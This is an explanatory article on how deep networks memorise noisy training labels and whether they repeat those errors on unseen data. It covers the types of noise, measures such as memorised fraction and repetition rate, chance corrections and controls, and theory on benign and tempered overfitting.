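# Memorisation of Noisy Labels by Deep Networks, and Whether the Errors Are Repeated on Unseen Data

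## Wrong labels in training data

Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset, such as a photograph of a frog labelled "cat" or a mobile phone that its seller listed among the batteries. The noise rate is the share of examples with a wrong label. Deep neural networks, the many-layered models used in most current machine learning, can learn to output the wrong label for every mislabelled training example. They do not necessarily make the same mistakes on unseen data, and a network that reproduces every error in its training data may repeat almost none of them there. It is also possible for a network to repeat errors on new data without having memorised individual wrong labels.

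### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of mangoes on a market stall. The input is two numbers, for colour and softness, and the classes are "good" and "not good". Someone who has already eaten some of the mangoes has a sample of labelled inputs, and wants a rule that also works for the mangoes still on the stall. Much of the research on label noise uses a harder classification task, CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck.

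In a neural network, the rule depends on many adjustable weights. The network outputs a probability for each class, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the label. An algorithm, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. It does this for a small batch of examples at a time and goes through the whole collection many times. Each full pass is called an epoch.

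The given label is the one the dataset supplies, and the true label is the correct one. Training uses only the given label, so a frog labelled "cat" pushes the weights towards "cat" just as a real cat would. The algorithm cannot simply ignore examples that look out of place. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) explain in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in machine learning, that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a correct example of a rare kind. A network that did not fit unusual examples would avoid the errors but also fail to learn the rare kinds.

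Good results on the training examples therefore prove little about how a model will do on new data, so researchers hold back a validation set and a test set. They use the validation set to compare versions of a model, pick settings and decide when to stop training. Because they choose the version that does best on it, that version's validation score tends to be too high. They use the test set, which played no part in these choices, for a final estimate. Copies of held-back examples in the training data can make both scores unreliable. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, assembled 2.4 million images from the web, they deleted the 5,000 training images that most resembled validation or test images.

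Which of the data sets contain errors also matters. In the usual research design, the training and validation sets contain wrong labels and the test set does not. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024), a study of mislabelled products in an online marketplace, follows this design, with 72% of the data for training, 8% for validation and 20% for a clean test. The design copies a common practical situation, in which a team has one large pool of doubtful labels, takes its validation set from that pool, and pays people to check a smaller test set if it can afford to.

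Even datasets treated as clean contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in the test data of ten standard datasets. They used an algorithm to flag suspect labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each of those selected for checking. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the doodles of QuickDraw. The estimate for the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 6%.

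### Where wrong labels come from

Many datasets get their labels from crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers relabel the CIFAR-10 training images at three cents for ten images, with three workers for each image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. Majority voting among the three cut this to 9%, and all three agreed on only 60% of the images. Some of these mistakes are understandable, since the photographs are only 32 pixels across.

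Collecting labelled images from the web costs less than paying workers to label them. Li and colleagues searched Google and Flickr for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used the search term as the label for every image returned. "Crane" names both a bird and a machine, so they had to search for "crane bird" and "crane truck" separately. Three people checked each image in a sample of 200,000, and for about 20% of the images none of the three accepted the label. The errors were concentrated in certain classes. 199 of the 200 images under "tractor" passed the check, but only 24 of the 200 under "lighter" did.

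In *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015) collected a million pictures from clothing shops and labelled each one using keywords in the seller's text. Only 61.54% of these labels matched a manual check. Some errors were accidental, because the text was unrelated to the picture. Others followed a pattern. For example, the hoodies that sellers listed as windbreakers or jackets resembled each other.

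Labels increasingly come from another model. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini marked a language model's answers to mathematics questions as right or wrong for the training and validation sets, and master's students marked a test set of 1,000. GPT-4o mini and the students agreed on 91% to 95% of the test answers, depending on the source of the questions. Some of the disagreements may be the students' mistakes, but a labelling model can also make the same kind of error repeatedly. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a model that consistently misclassifies certain topics. Averaging more labels from the same model does not correct such errors.

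### Types of noise

To study label errors under controlled conditions, researchers corrupt some of the labels in a clean dataset by a fixed rule. The simplest rule is symmetric noise, in which every wrong class is equally likely. With K classes and a noise rate of δ, each wrong label has probability δ/(K−1). Some of the resulting errors are obvious, such as an electric toothbrush labelled as a winter tyre.

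Some researchers draw the new label from all the classes, so it is sometimes the true one. With ten classes, a nominal noise rate of 40% then produces only 36% wrong labels. When every label is replaced, labels drawn at random from all ten classes carry no information about the images, whereas labels drawn at random from only the wrong classes each rule out one class. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST digits whose labels were all wrong in this way. Its accuracy on test digits was 0.5%, where guessing would give 10%, because it had in effect learned to avoid the correct class.

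In pair-flip noise, the wrong label is always the next class in the list. An annotator who keeps selecting the row below the correct one in a drop-down menu makes this kind of error. In CIFAR-10, whose classes are in alphabetical order, every mislabelled cat is labelled as a deer.

Symmetric and pair-flip noise are both types of class-conditional noise, in which the probability of each error depends only on the true class. A table of probabilities with one row for each true class and one column for each given label describes such noise completely. In an example from Northcutt and colleagues, people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. Class-conditional noise is a simplification because it gives every picture of a tiger the same chance of being mislabelled, however sharp or blurred the picture is.

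Under instance-dependent noise, the probability of a labelling error depends on the input itself. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) lower the contrast of a dog photograph step by step. The fur, snout and ears fade, leaving a silhouette that could pass for a black cat, whereas a sharp photograph of the same dog would be easy to label.

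Most human labelling errors seem to depend on the input as well as the class. This was true of the crowd labels that Wei and colleagues collected, where mistakes were concentrated among classes that look alike. Workers confused trucks and automobiles about 25% to 30% of the time.

The type of noise affects what a learner can extract from the data. A learner that predicts the most common label in each large group of similar inputs will be right as long as that label is the true one. With ten classes, the true label stays the most common until the noise rate reaches 90% under symmetric noise, or 50% under pair-flip noise. Instance-dependent noise concentrates errors in particular groups, so a wrong label can become the most common one there. For example, low-contrast images of dogs may be labelled "cat" more often than "dog". This also happens with human annotation. When Wei and colleagues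 had workers label CIFAR-100, the most common label was wrong for shrews, pine trees and streetcars. A network that learned the prevailing pattern in those labels would misclassify shrews without memorising any individual image.

### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) brought prominence to the question of whether networks can memorise wrong labels. The researchers replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a random class, so the images no longer helped to predict the labels. A network with about 1.6 million weights still fitted all 50,000 random labels, using the same settings as for the true labels and taking only a small multiple of the usual time. The researchers had expected training to stall or slow down a great deal. The network scored 9.78% on test images, about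 the same as guessing, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels.

On ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks also fitted random labels when the researchers replaced the images with random pixels. With weight decay and dropout, two standard techniques against overfitting, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels, although one smaller network on CIFAR-10 failed to fit random labels with weight decay. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is the count of numbers in each input. For CIFAR-10, that is little more than 100,000 weights. The proof guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that ordinary training can find them.

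Interpolation means training until the model fits every given label, including the wrong ones. This experiment showed that a perfect score on the training set is not evidence that a network has learned anything general. It also undercut the standard explanation of why networks do well on new data. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, classical theory guarantees a small gap between training error and error on new data when the learning method can reach only a limited range of functions. Networks that can fit any labels are not limited in this way, yet they do well on new data when trained on true labels.

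Zhang and colleagues left open why such large models do well on new data. They wrote that no one had found a formal measure by which these models are simple. The common answer since then has been that training tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity, a property of a single trained model, to accuracy on new data.

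The experiment also could not show whether networks repeat the errors they memorise. Random labels contain no pattern, so no particular error could carry over to a test image. In intermediate cases, the researchers corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the amount of corruption. But test error counts every wrong answer alike, so it cannot distinguish a network that has learned specific mistakes from one that has become somewhat worse overall.

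A network trained on random labels can still learn something from the images, even if it performs at chance on the test set. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pretraining networks on random labels helped later training on new images in some set-ups and hurt it in others.

### One mislabelled lamp

"Memorisation" has no settled meaning. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found contradictory definitions, and many papers that use the word to mean "learning" or "fitting". Here, a network memorises a wrong label when it outputs that label for the training example that carried it. It repeats an error when it outputs the wrong label given to an example that it never saw in training.

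One error that Rączkowska and colleagues describe is a ceiling dome, a lamp that sits flat against the ceiling, listed as a pendant lamp. Suppose a network trains on this listing among many thousands of others, and other sellers sometimes make the same mistake.

If the network outputs "ceiling dome" for this listing and for other domes, it has neither memorised the error nor repeated it. Many networks behave this way in the first phase of training, known as early learning, when they output the true label even for mislabelled examples.

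With more training, the network may memorise this one listing as an exception, outputting "pendant lamp" for it while still getting every other dome right. Baygorrea and Gomes saw something similar on handwritten digits with symmetric noise. As training went on, the network's predictions depended more and more on the wrong labels in its training set. The researchers afterwards drew wrong labels for unseen digits by the same rule, and the dependence of the network's predictions on those labels stayed near zero. One should expect this when the errors have nothing to do with how a digit looks.

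The network may also output "pendant lamp" for this listing and for unseen domes that other sellers put in the wrong category. Shoppers will notice this, because the mistake now reaches new products. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in networks trained on ImageNet. On unseen test images with wrong labels, larger networks matched the wrong label more often than smaller ones did. Such matches may not all come from wrong training labels, because a network trained on perfect labels would also sometimes mistake a dome for a pendant lamp.

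In the remaining case, the network classifies the mislabelled listing correctly but gets unseen domes wrong. It can happen if the seller wrote an unusually clear title, so that the network gets the listing right despite its label, while vaguer titles elsewhere follow a pattern the network learned from other sellers' mistakes. Checking only the training set could easily miss the problem.

When the network answers "pendant lamp" for the listing itself, it may have memorised that listing's wrong label, or it may have learned from other dome lamps wrongly labelled as pendants to classify such lamps that way. In the second case, it would have given the same answer even if the listing had not been in the training set. The direct way to find out which happened is to train again without the listing.

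## How memorising and repeating are measured

Retraining a network without each doubtfully labelled example takes a lot of computation, so most studies use a method that needs less. Researchers take examples for which they have both the given label and the true label, run the trained network on them once, and count how often its output matches each label. Matches with wrong labels measure memorising when counted over the training set and repeating when counted over held-out data.

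All of the measures below require the true labels as well as the noisy ones. Researchers who corrupt a clean dataset have both from the start. If people made the errors, someone has to find and correct them first.

### On the training set

The memorised fraction, M, is the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network outputs the wrong given label. R is the share for which it still outputs the true label.

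M = (mislabelled training examples given their wrong label) / (all mislabelled training examples)

R = (mislabelled training examples given their true label) / (all mislabelled training examples)

In early learning, R is high and M is close to zero. At interpolation, M is 1 and R is 0. In between, the network can also predict a third class, so M and R need not add up to 1, and R can fall without an equal rise in M. In Baygorrea and Gomes's digit experiments with 80% symmetric noise, such predictions made up 36% of the total on mislabelled examples around the sixteenth epoch, but only 3% by the end of training.

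Other papers use M and R under different names. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Its "Mem-Noisy" score is M, the share of these wrongly labelled sums for which the model gives the wrong answer it was trained on. Its "Mem-Corrected" score is R, the share for which the model gives the right answer.

*How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses "memorised" more broadly. It counts any training example as memorised, correctly labelled or not, if the network's most common output for it over the last few epochs matches the given label. Memorisation precision is the share of memorised examples whose labels are correct, and memorisation recall is the share of correctly labelled examples that the network has memorised. If the noise rate is 40% and the network has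 fitted 95% of the correct labels and 5% of the wrong ones, recall is 0.95 and precision is 0.57/0.59, or about 0.97. Once the network has fitted every label, recall reaches 1 and precision falls to 0.60, the share of correct labels in the dataset. Because precision depends on the noise rate as well as on M, it cannot be compared directly between datasets with different noise rates.

M also has a weakness, because a network that has barely begun to learn confuses classes, and some of those confusions will match a wrong label by chance. If it outputs "deer" for a fifth of all cats, and the noise relabels some cats as "deer", it will match about a fifth of those wrong labels without having memorised any of them.

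The chance level is the value M would take if the predictions did not depend on which examples were mislabelled. To compute it, let m(y, k) be the share of all training examples of true class y for which the network outputs class k. Each mislabelled example has a true class y and a given label k, so look up m(y, k) for each one and take the average:

M_chance = average of m(y, k) over all mislabelled training examples

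corrected M = (M − M_chance) / (1 − M_chance)

The corrected value is 0 when matches are no more frequent than chance and 1 when the network has memorised every wrong label. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how much two raters agree beyond chance.

Correcting M for chance can change the conclusion. Under 40% pair-flip noise, Baygorrea and Gomes measured M = 0.210 after one epoch, but the chance level was 0.194, so the corrected value is 0.016/0.806, or about 0.02. Without the correction, the network would seem to have memorised a fifth of the errors. It was outputting the next digit for part of each class, whether or not the example was mislabelled. Uncorrected M passed 10% after 1.8 epochs on average, and corrected M only after 6.9.

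With symmetric noise, correcting for chance makes little difference at moderate noise rates, because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes and a model's early mistakes seldom match the wrong label an example was given. The chance level after one epoch was at most 0.021 for noise rates up to 80%, but rose to 0.112 when every label was wrong.

The corrected value is not a share of examples, because the memorised examples themselves raise the chance level. Suppose 400 of 1,000 training cats are labelled "deer", and the network has memorised 200 of these and classifies the other 800 cats correctly. M is 0.5. The network outputs "deer" for 200 of the 1,000 cats, so the chance level is 0.2 and the corrected value is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The correction is most useful for deciding whether memorising has begun. Once M is well above chance, the uncorrected value is easier to interpret.

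### On held-out data

Three shares describe a network's behaviour on held-out data with some wrong labels. The repetition rate, Q, and K are the held-out counterparts of M and R, respectively. K no longer stands for the number of classes. C is the accuracy on the correctly labelled held-out examples.

Q = (mislabelled held-out examples given their wrong label) / (all mislabelled held-out examples)

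K = (mislabelled held-out examples given their true label) / (all mislabelled held-out examples)

C = (correctly labelled held-out examples given their true label) / (all correctly labelled held-out examples)

Rączkowska and colleagues computed all three on their marketplace data. They called Q "memorized", but they measured it on validation data, whose labels the network cannot have memorised. They chose validation data deliberately, because a high Q then means that the network repeats errors on products it has not seen. Q rose to about 70% for the sellers' real mistakes and stayed near zero for symmetric and pair-flip noise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used a similar measure. It trained large language models on labels from smaller ones and measured how often the two agreed on inputs that the smaller model got wrong.

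The held-out errors must come from the same process as the training errors. Researchers apply the same rule to both sets when they inject noise, and usually split one pool of examples at random when the errors are human. A random split can put near-copies of an example in both sets. If a seller lists the same lamp ten times in the wrong category, for instance, some of those listings may end up in the training set and others in the held-out set. A model that predicts the wrong category for the held-out listings may have memorised the error from the training listings rather than repeated it on new data.

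Q is also less precise than ordinary accuracy because it uses only the mislabelled examples. A held-out set of 10,000 examples with a noise rate of 10% has about 1,000 of these. If the measured Q is 0.20, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.175 to 0.225.

### How repeated errors distort accuracy

Noisy validation accuracy and clean test accuracy both follow from Q, K, C and the noise rate, r. A correctly labelled example counts as right under either score if the network outputs its label. A mislabelled example counts as right under the noisy score when the network repeats the error, and under the clean score when the network outputs the true label:

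noisy accuracy = (1 − r)C + rQ

clean accuracy = (1 − r)C + rK

Two hypothetical models are scored on held-out data with 15% wrong labels. Each gets 75% of the correctly labelled examples right. Model A almost never repeats a wrong label, while model B repeats most of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| C, accuracy on correctly labelled examples | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Q, repetition rate | 0.02 | 0.70 |
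| K, true label on mislabelled examples | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Noisy accuracy | 0.6405 | 0.7425 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.7425 | 0.6675 |

Model B scores ten percentage points higher than model A on noisy validation data, so a team choosing by that score would pick model B, even though model A is 7.5 points better against the true labels. Even a fairly large advantage for model A on the correctly labelled examples would not correct the choice, because its C would have to exceed 0.87, with everything else unchanged, before it scored higher on the noisy data.

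The difference between a model's two scores is r(Q − K), where Q is its accuracy on the mislabelled images against the original labels and K is its accuracy on them against the corrected labels. The distortion therefore grows with the noise rate r. This helps to explain a result from Northcutt and colleagues, who tested 34 networks on the ImageNet validation set and could correct the labels of fewer than 1,500 images. Removing the wrong labels did not change the ranking of the networks. On the mislabelled images alone, the ranking changed drastically between the original and corrected labels, and networks with lower capacity tended to do better on the corrected labels.

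### The same confusion or the same inputs

Q can be high because the network confuses two classes as often as the labellers did (class-level repetition), or because it makes mistakes on the same inputs that the labellers got wrong (instance-level repetition).

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, gave a clear example of a network repeating label errors at class level. They gave the CIFAR-10 images only two labels, "animal" and "object", and changed the label of 30% of the training cats to "object". They then trained a network until it fitted every label. On unseen images, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and mostly classified the other animals correctly, although it had been given no separate labels for cats and dogs. They picked the mislabelled cats at random, so the network could not have learned which individual cats to get wrong.

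Suppose the same random rule mislabels 300 of 1,000 unseen cats, and the network classifies 300 of the 1,000 as objects. The two groups will overlap by about 90 cats, so Q, the fraction of mislabelled cats that the network classifies as objects, is about 90/300, or 0.30. The network also classifies about 210 of the 700 correctly labelled cats as objects, which is the same fraction.

Now suppose the labellers made their 300 mistakes on the blurriest pictures, and the network classifies 240 of those pictures and 60 of the others as objects. It still classifies 300 cats as objects, so its table of confusions by class would be the same. But Q is now 0.80, and the rate on the correctly labelled cats is 60/700, or about 0.09.

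A network can therefore predict a class at about the right frequency and still misclassify individual examples, even where there is no label noise. Nakkiran and Bansal tested AlexNet, an early image network, on the 116 dog varieties in ImageNet. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and the network classified 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, but it was wrong about whether a dog was a terrier in about 9% of cases.

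The arithmetic of the cats holds for all class-conditional noise, because the given label depends only on the true class. For a held-out example, the network's output depends on the input and on weights that training fixed without that example. Among held-out inputs of true class y, the given label therefore carries no information about the output, and

If a network's output is independent of the given label once the true class is known, then P(output k | true class y, given label k) = P(output k | true class y) = P(output k | true class y, given label y). In that case, the network outputs k for examples of class y equally often whether they are labelled k or y.

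On the left is the repetition rate for one kind of error, class y mislabelled as k. On the right is the rate at which the network outputs k for correctly labelled examples of class y. Call that rate F(y, k), and let w(y, k) be the share of mislabelled held-out examples that belong to this kind of error. Adding up over all kinds of error gives the value of Q to expect from class-level confusion alone:

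Q_class = sum of w(y, k) × F(y, k) over all pairs of true class y and wrong label k

Under class-conditional noise, Q and Q_class should differ only by sampling error, so only a larger gap, Q − Q_class, is evidence of instance-level repetition. The gap is zero in the random case above and about 0.71 in the blurred case.

The same reasoning applies to K. Under class-conditional noise, K should equal the accuracy on correctly labelled examples when the classes are weighted in the same proportions as in the mislabelled examples. Model A's figures, K = 0.70 and C = 0.75, are close enough to fit this. Model B's figures, K = 0.20 and C = 0.75, do not fit unless nearly all the mislabelled examples are in classes where the model also does badly on correctly labelled examples.

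Estimating F(y, k) requires correctly labelled examples of every affected class, and these can be scarce. The marketplace data has 5,692 categories, so a validation set of about 40,000 products averages only seven per category. Estimates for single categories would be of little use, but the weighted sum pools thousands of examples and is more reliable. It is least reliable when most of a category's products are mislabelled, because few correctly labelled ones remain.

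Work on whether machines and people make similar mistakes has produced related statistics. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, propose one for each level. Their class-level error similarity compares, class by class, the distributions of wrong answers from two systems. It needs only each system's table of confusions, so one can use it on old results whose individual predictions are lost. Their misclassification agreement uses individual examples. It takes the inputs that both systems got wrong and asks how often they chose the same wrong class:

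misclassification agreement = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of joint errors on which the two systems chose the same class, and p_e is the share expected if they chose independently. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses the same measure.

The given labels can serve as one of the two systems. The joint errors are then the mislabelled held-out examples that the network also gets wrong. These make up a share 1 − K of all mislabelled held-out examples, so p_o is Q/(1 − K). For model A it is 0.02/0.30, or about 0.07. For model B it is 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88, which means that most of the model's errors on mislabelled examples match the given label.

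Misclassification agreement does not isolate instance-level repetition, however, because its chance term pools all the classes. For example, under pair-flip noise, a network's own errors might always go to the next class but fall on random inputs. Every joint error would then be a match, so the measure would reach its maximum of 1 even though the network is no more likely to fail on mislabelled inputs than on others. An older statistic, error consistency, compares which inputs the two systems get wrong. It takes the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong and corrects it for the agreement expected from their accuracies. It is 0.04 for model A and 0.37 for model B. But it ignores which wrong class each system gives, and it too can rise merely because both systems make more errors on the same classes. Comparing Q with Q_class avoids both problems.

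### Memorisation information

Baygorrea and Gomes use a measure that makes the comparison within each true class automatically. It is the memorisation information:

memorisation information = I(prediction; given label | true label) / H(given label | true label)

The denominator is an entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the given label once the true label is known. If no cats are mislabelled, this uncertainty is zero for cats. If 30% of cats are labelled "object" and the rest are labelled correctly, it is about 0.88 bits per cat. The numerator is a mutual information, the amount by which seeing the network's prediction reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 when the prediction adds no information about the given label beyond what the true label provides, and 1 when the prediction and the true label together determine the given label.

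A network that classifies a random 30% of unseen cats as objects scores 0 here, because its output for a particular cat doesn't help predict that cat's label. The network whose errors were mostly on the blurred cats scores 0.42. Both make the same number of errors, and computing F over all the cats, instead of only the correctly labelled ones, would give them about the same Q_class.

In Baygorrea and Gomes's digit experiments with symmetric noise, the measure ended between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training set and between 0.014 and 0.031 on the held-out digits. In theory, the held-out value is exactly zero under class-conditional noise, by the same argument that makes Q equal to Q_class. The small remainder comes from estimating the information from a finite sample, which biases the estimate upwards. To measure this bias, the researchers shuffled the given labels among examples of the same true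 class and recomputed the value. After they subtracted the bias, the held-out value stayed within 0.0034 of zero.

Unlike M, memorisation information does not need correcting for chance. After one epoch of training with 40% pair-flip noise, M was 0.210 and the memorisation information was 0.003. But it is not a share of examples. When the network has memorised half of 400 cats mislabelled as deer, M is 0.5 and the memorisation information is 0.33.

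High memorisation information also does not show that the network outputs the wrong labels. For every mislabelled training example, a network could output the class after the wrong label in some fixed order. Its M would be 0, but its memorisation information would be 1, because anyone who knows the rule can recover each given label from the output. Real networks do not seem to behave like this. In the digit experiments, memorisation information stayed within about 0.05 of a lower bound computed from the training accuracies on correct and wrong labels, so for those runs it added little to M beyond removing the chance level.

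On held-out data with instance-dependent noise, a value above zero may mean that the network learned a pattern in the labellers' mistakes, or only that some inputs are difficult for both labellers and networks. A gap between Q and Q_class has the same two possible explanations.

### Why the repetition rate needs a control

Even a network trained on perfect labels would mistake some dome lamps for pendants, so its Q would be above zero. A raw Q therefore includes both errors learned from wrong labels and errors the network would have made anyway.

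This floor varies widely between pairs of classes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured it on CIFAR-10 for a study of deliberately altered labels. They trained a network on correct labels and counted how often it classified slightly modified test images of one class as another. It classified 6.1% of the dogs as cats, but only 0.1% of the trucks as deer. They conclude that error rates for different pairs of classes cannot be compared without knowing this floor.

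Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) use another control in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, which studies how to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained network. They swapped the labels of some training images between two classes, such as cats and dogs, then trained one network on all the data and another on the data without the swapped images. For each network, they counted confusions between the two classes, separately on the swapped training images and on unseen images. The second network's counts show how much confusion occurs without training on the swapped labels.

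Their experiments also show why one needs both counts. Stopping training early and using CutMix, which pastes parts of training images together, greatly reduced the confusion on the swapped training images but left the confusion on unseen images about the same. When the researchers instead gave random wrong labels to randomly chosen images, they could not detect any resulting confusion on unseen images, although the network had memorised the wrong labels.

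Both controls count confusions between chosen classes and not matches with wrong labels on individual held-out examples. The same idea carries over to Q, and anyone who has true labels for the training set could run the check. Train two networks with the same design and settings, one on the given labels and one on the true labels, and compute Q for both on the same mislabelled held-out examples:

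excess repetition = Q (trained on given labels) − Q (trained on true labels)

Suppose model B's repetition rate falls from 0.70 to 0.25 when it is trained on true labels. The wrong training labels then account for about 0.45 of the 0.70. If the rate falls only to 0.65, the wrong labels made little difference, and the mislabelled inputs are probably ambiguous. In that case, some of the supposed true labels may also be wrong. The main text of the marketplace study gives the accuracy of a network trained on corrected labels but not its repetition rate, so the study's 70% figure has no such baseline.

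Part of the excess will be accidental, because training on wrong labels makes a network worse in general and some of its additional mistakes will happen to match a wrong label. With ten classes and errors spread evenly, one wrong answer in nine would match. It helps to compare the two networks on Q/(1 − K), the share of a network's mistakes on these examples that match the labeller's. Training each network several times from different random starting weights also helps, since Q will vary from run to run.

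When only the training examples known to be wrong have been checked, researchers can remove them instead of correcting them, as Goel and colleagues did. This makes the comparison less clean, because the second network has fewer examples and perhaps a different balance of classes. In the marketplace data, the mistakes are concentrated in a few categories, so removing the mislabelled examples could remove most of the training examples for those categories.

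## Theory: does a network that fits wrong labels repeat them?

### The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule is the simplest method that memorises every wrong label. It keeps the whole training set, finds the training example closest to each new input, and outputs that example's given label. It has no weights to adjust, so calculating how often it repeats errors takes only simple arithmetic.

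Suppose there are two classes, and 15% of the labels in both the training set and the held-out data are flipped at random. Suppose also that the training set is so large that the training example closest to a new input almost always has the same true class as that input.

Each training example is its own closest example, so the rule reproduces every given label, and M is 100%. For a new input, the rule outputs the wrong class whenever the closest training example has a flipped label. That happens 15% of the time, so clean test accuracy is 85%.

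The repetition rate, Q, is also 15%. When a held-out example's own label is wrong, its neighbour's label is still wrong with probability 15%, because the flips are independent. If both labels are wrong, they must be the same, because there are only two classes.

The rule disagrees with a held-out label when exactly one of the two labels, the neighbour's or the held-out example's own, is wrong:

0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255

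A classifier that always output the true class would disagree with 15% of these noisy labels. Memorising therefore lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points against true labels but by only 10.5 against noisy ones. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, give the general formulas, which go back to a 1967 paper by Cover and Hart. At a noise rate of r, a memorising classifier's error is r against true labels and 2r(1 − r) against noisy ones.

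All of this repetition is at class level. The rule also misclassifies 15% of the correctly labelled held-out examples, so Q is no higher than Q_class. With ten classes and symmetric noise, the rule would still misclassify 15% of new inputs, but Q would fall to 0.15/9, or about 1.7%, because two wrong labels for inputs of the same class would match only one time in nine.

Letting several neighbours vote reduces the errors. The majority is wrong about 6% of the time with three voters and less than 3% with five. But voting also memorises fewer of the training labels. With three voters, a mislabelled training example is one of its own voters, and it keeps its wrong label only if at least one of the other two is also wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. For a neural network, the question is whether it can fit every training label, as a single neighbour does, and still make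 as few errors on new inputs as a large vote.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by what happens to their error on new data as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the lowest any classifier could achieve, catastrophic if it rises to that of random guessing, and tempered if it settles in between. In the example above, the lowest possible error against noisy labels is 15% and guessing gives 50%, so the nearest-neighbour rule, at 25.5%, is tempered.

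With two classes and random flips, these categories also determine the repetition rate, because any mistake on a mislabelled held-out example must match its wrong label. A network that overfits benignly has M = 100% and Q close to zero. Under tempered overfitting, Q stays above zero however much data there is. With more than two classes, the categories determine how many mistakes a network makes but not whether they match the labellers' mistakes.

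Mallinar and colleagues found tempered overfitting in networks that fitted all their training labels. They trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles, with up to 40,000 training images. Its error on clean test images grew with the share of flipped training labels and levelled off above zero as they added data. They also trained a simpler network on random points in ten dimensions that all had the same true label. When a small share of the training labels were wrong, this network still output the wrong class for some new points.

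They also analysed kernel regression, a method for predicting numbers. Very wide networks behave like it under certain conditions. For one common version, the Laplace kernel, the error on noisy data tends to (1 + 1/d)σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of input dimensions. Fitting the noise therefore doubles the lowest possible error in one dimension but adds only a tenth to it in ten dimensions. The Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically when nothing stops it from fitting the noise. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous.

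### How the number of dimensions matters

Kornowski and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions has a similar effect on neural networks. In their task every true label is +1, and each given label flips to −1 with probability r. The two-layer networks use ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant (the bias), or zero if that total is negative. Training continues after the networks fit every label, until the proportions between the weights settle. Earlier theorems had shown that such training tends towards solutions to the problem of finding the smallest weights that give an output of at least +1 for each example labelled +1 and at most −1 for each example labelled −1.

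When the inputs are spread evenly along a line, overfitting is tempered. For any local minimum of the smallest-weights problem, the error on new inputs is proportional to r once the sample is large. The proof uses a mislabelled example with a correctly labelled one on each side. Between the mislabelled example and the next one, the network's output follows a straight line from −1 to +1, so it crosses zero halfway. Inputs nearer to the mislabelled example get its wrong label, as they would under the nearest-neighbour rule.

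In very many dimensions, overfitting is benign. Random inputs are then almost at right angles to one another, so the network can correct its output for one of them without noticeably changing its output for the others. The cheapest way to fit the labels is to use the biases to make +1 the default answer and add a separate correction for each "−1" example. Three conditions apply:

- The noise rate is below some constant.
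- The trained weights are not much larger than the smallest that would fit the labels.
- The number of dimensions is larger than the square of the number of examples, give or take constants and logarithms.

This proof depends on the biases. Without them, a network of two units gets at least half of all new inputs wrong if even one training label is −1.

The researchers ran experiments between these extremes, with 500 or 2,000 examples. As the number of dimensions rose relative to the sample size, the error fell gradually from roughly proportional to r to nearly zero. Networks of 50 and 3,000 units behaved almost identically. At noise rates near 50%, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions.

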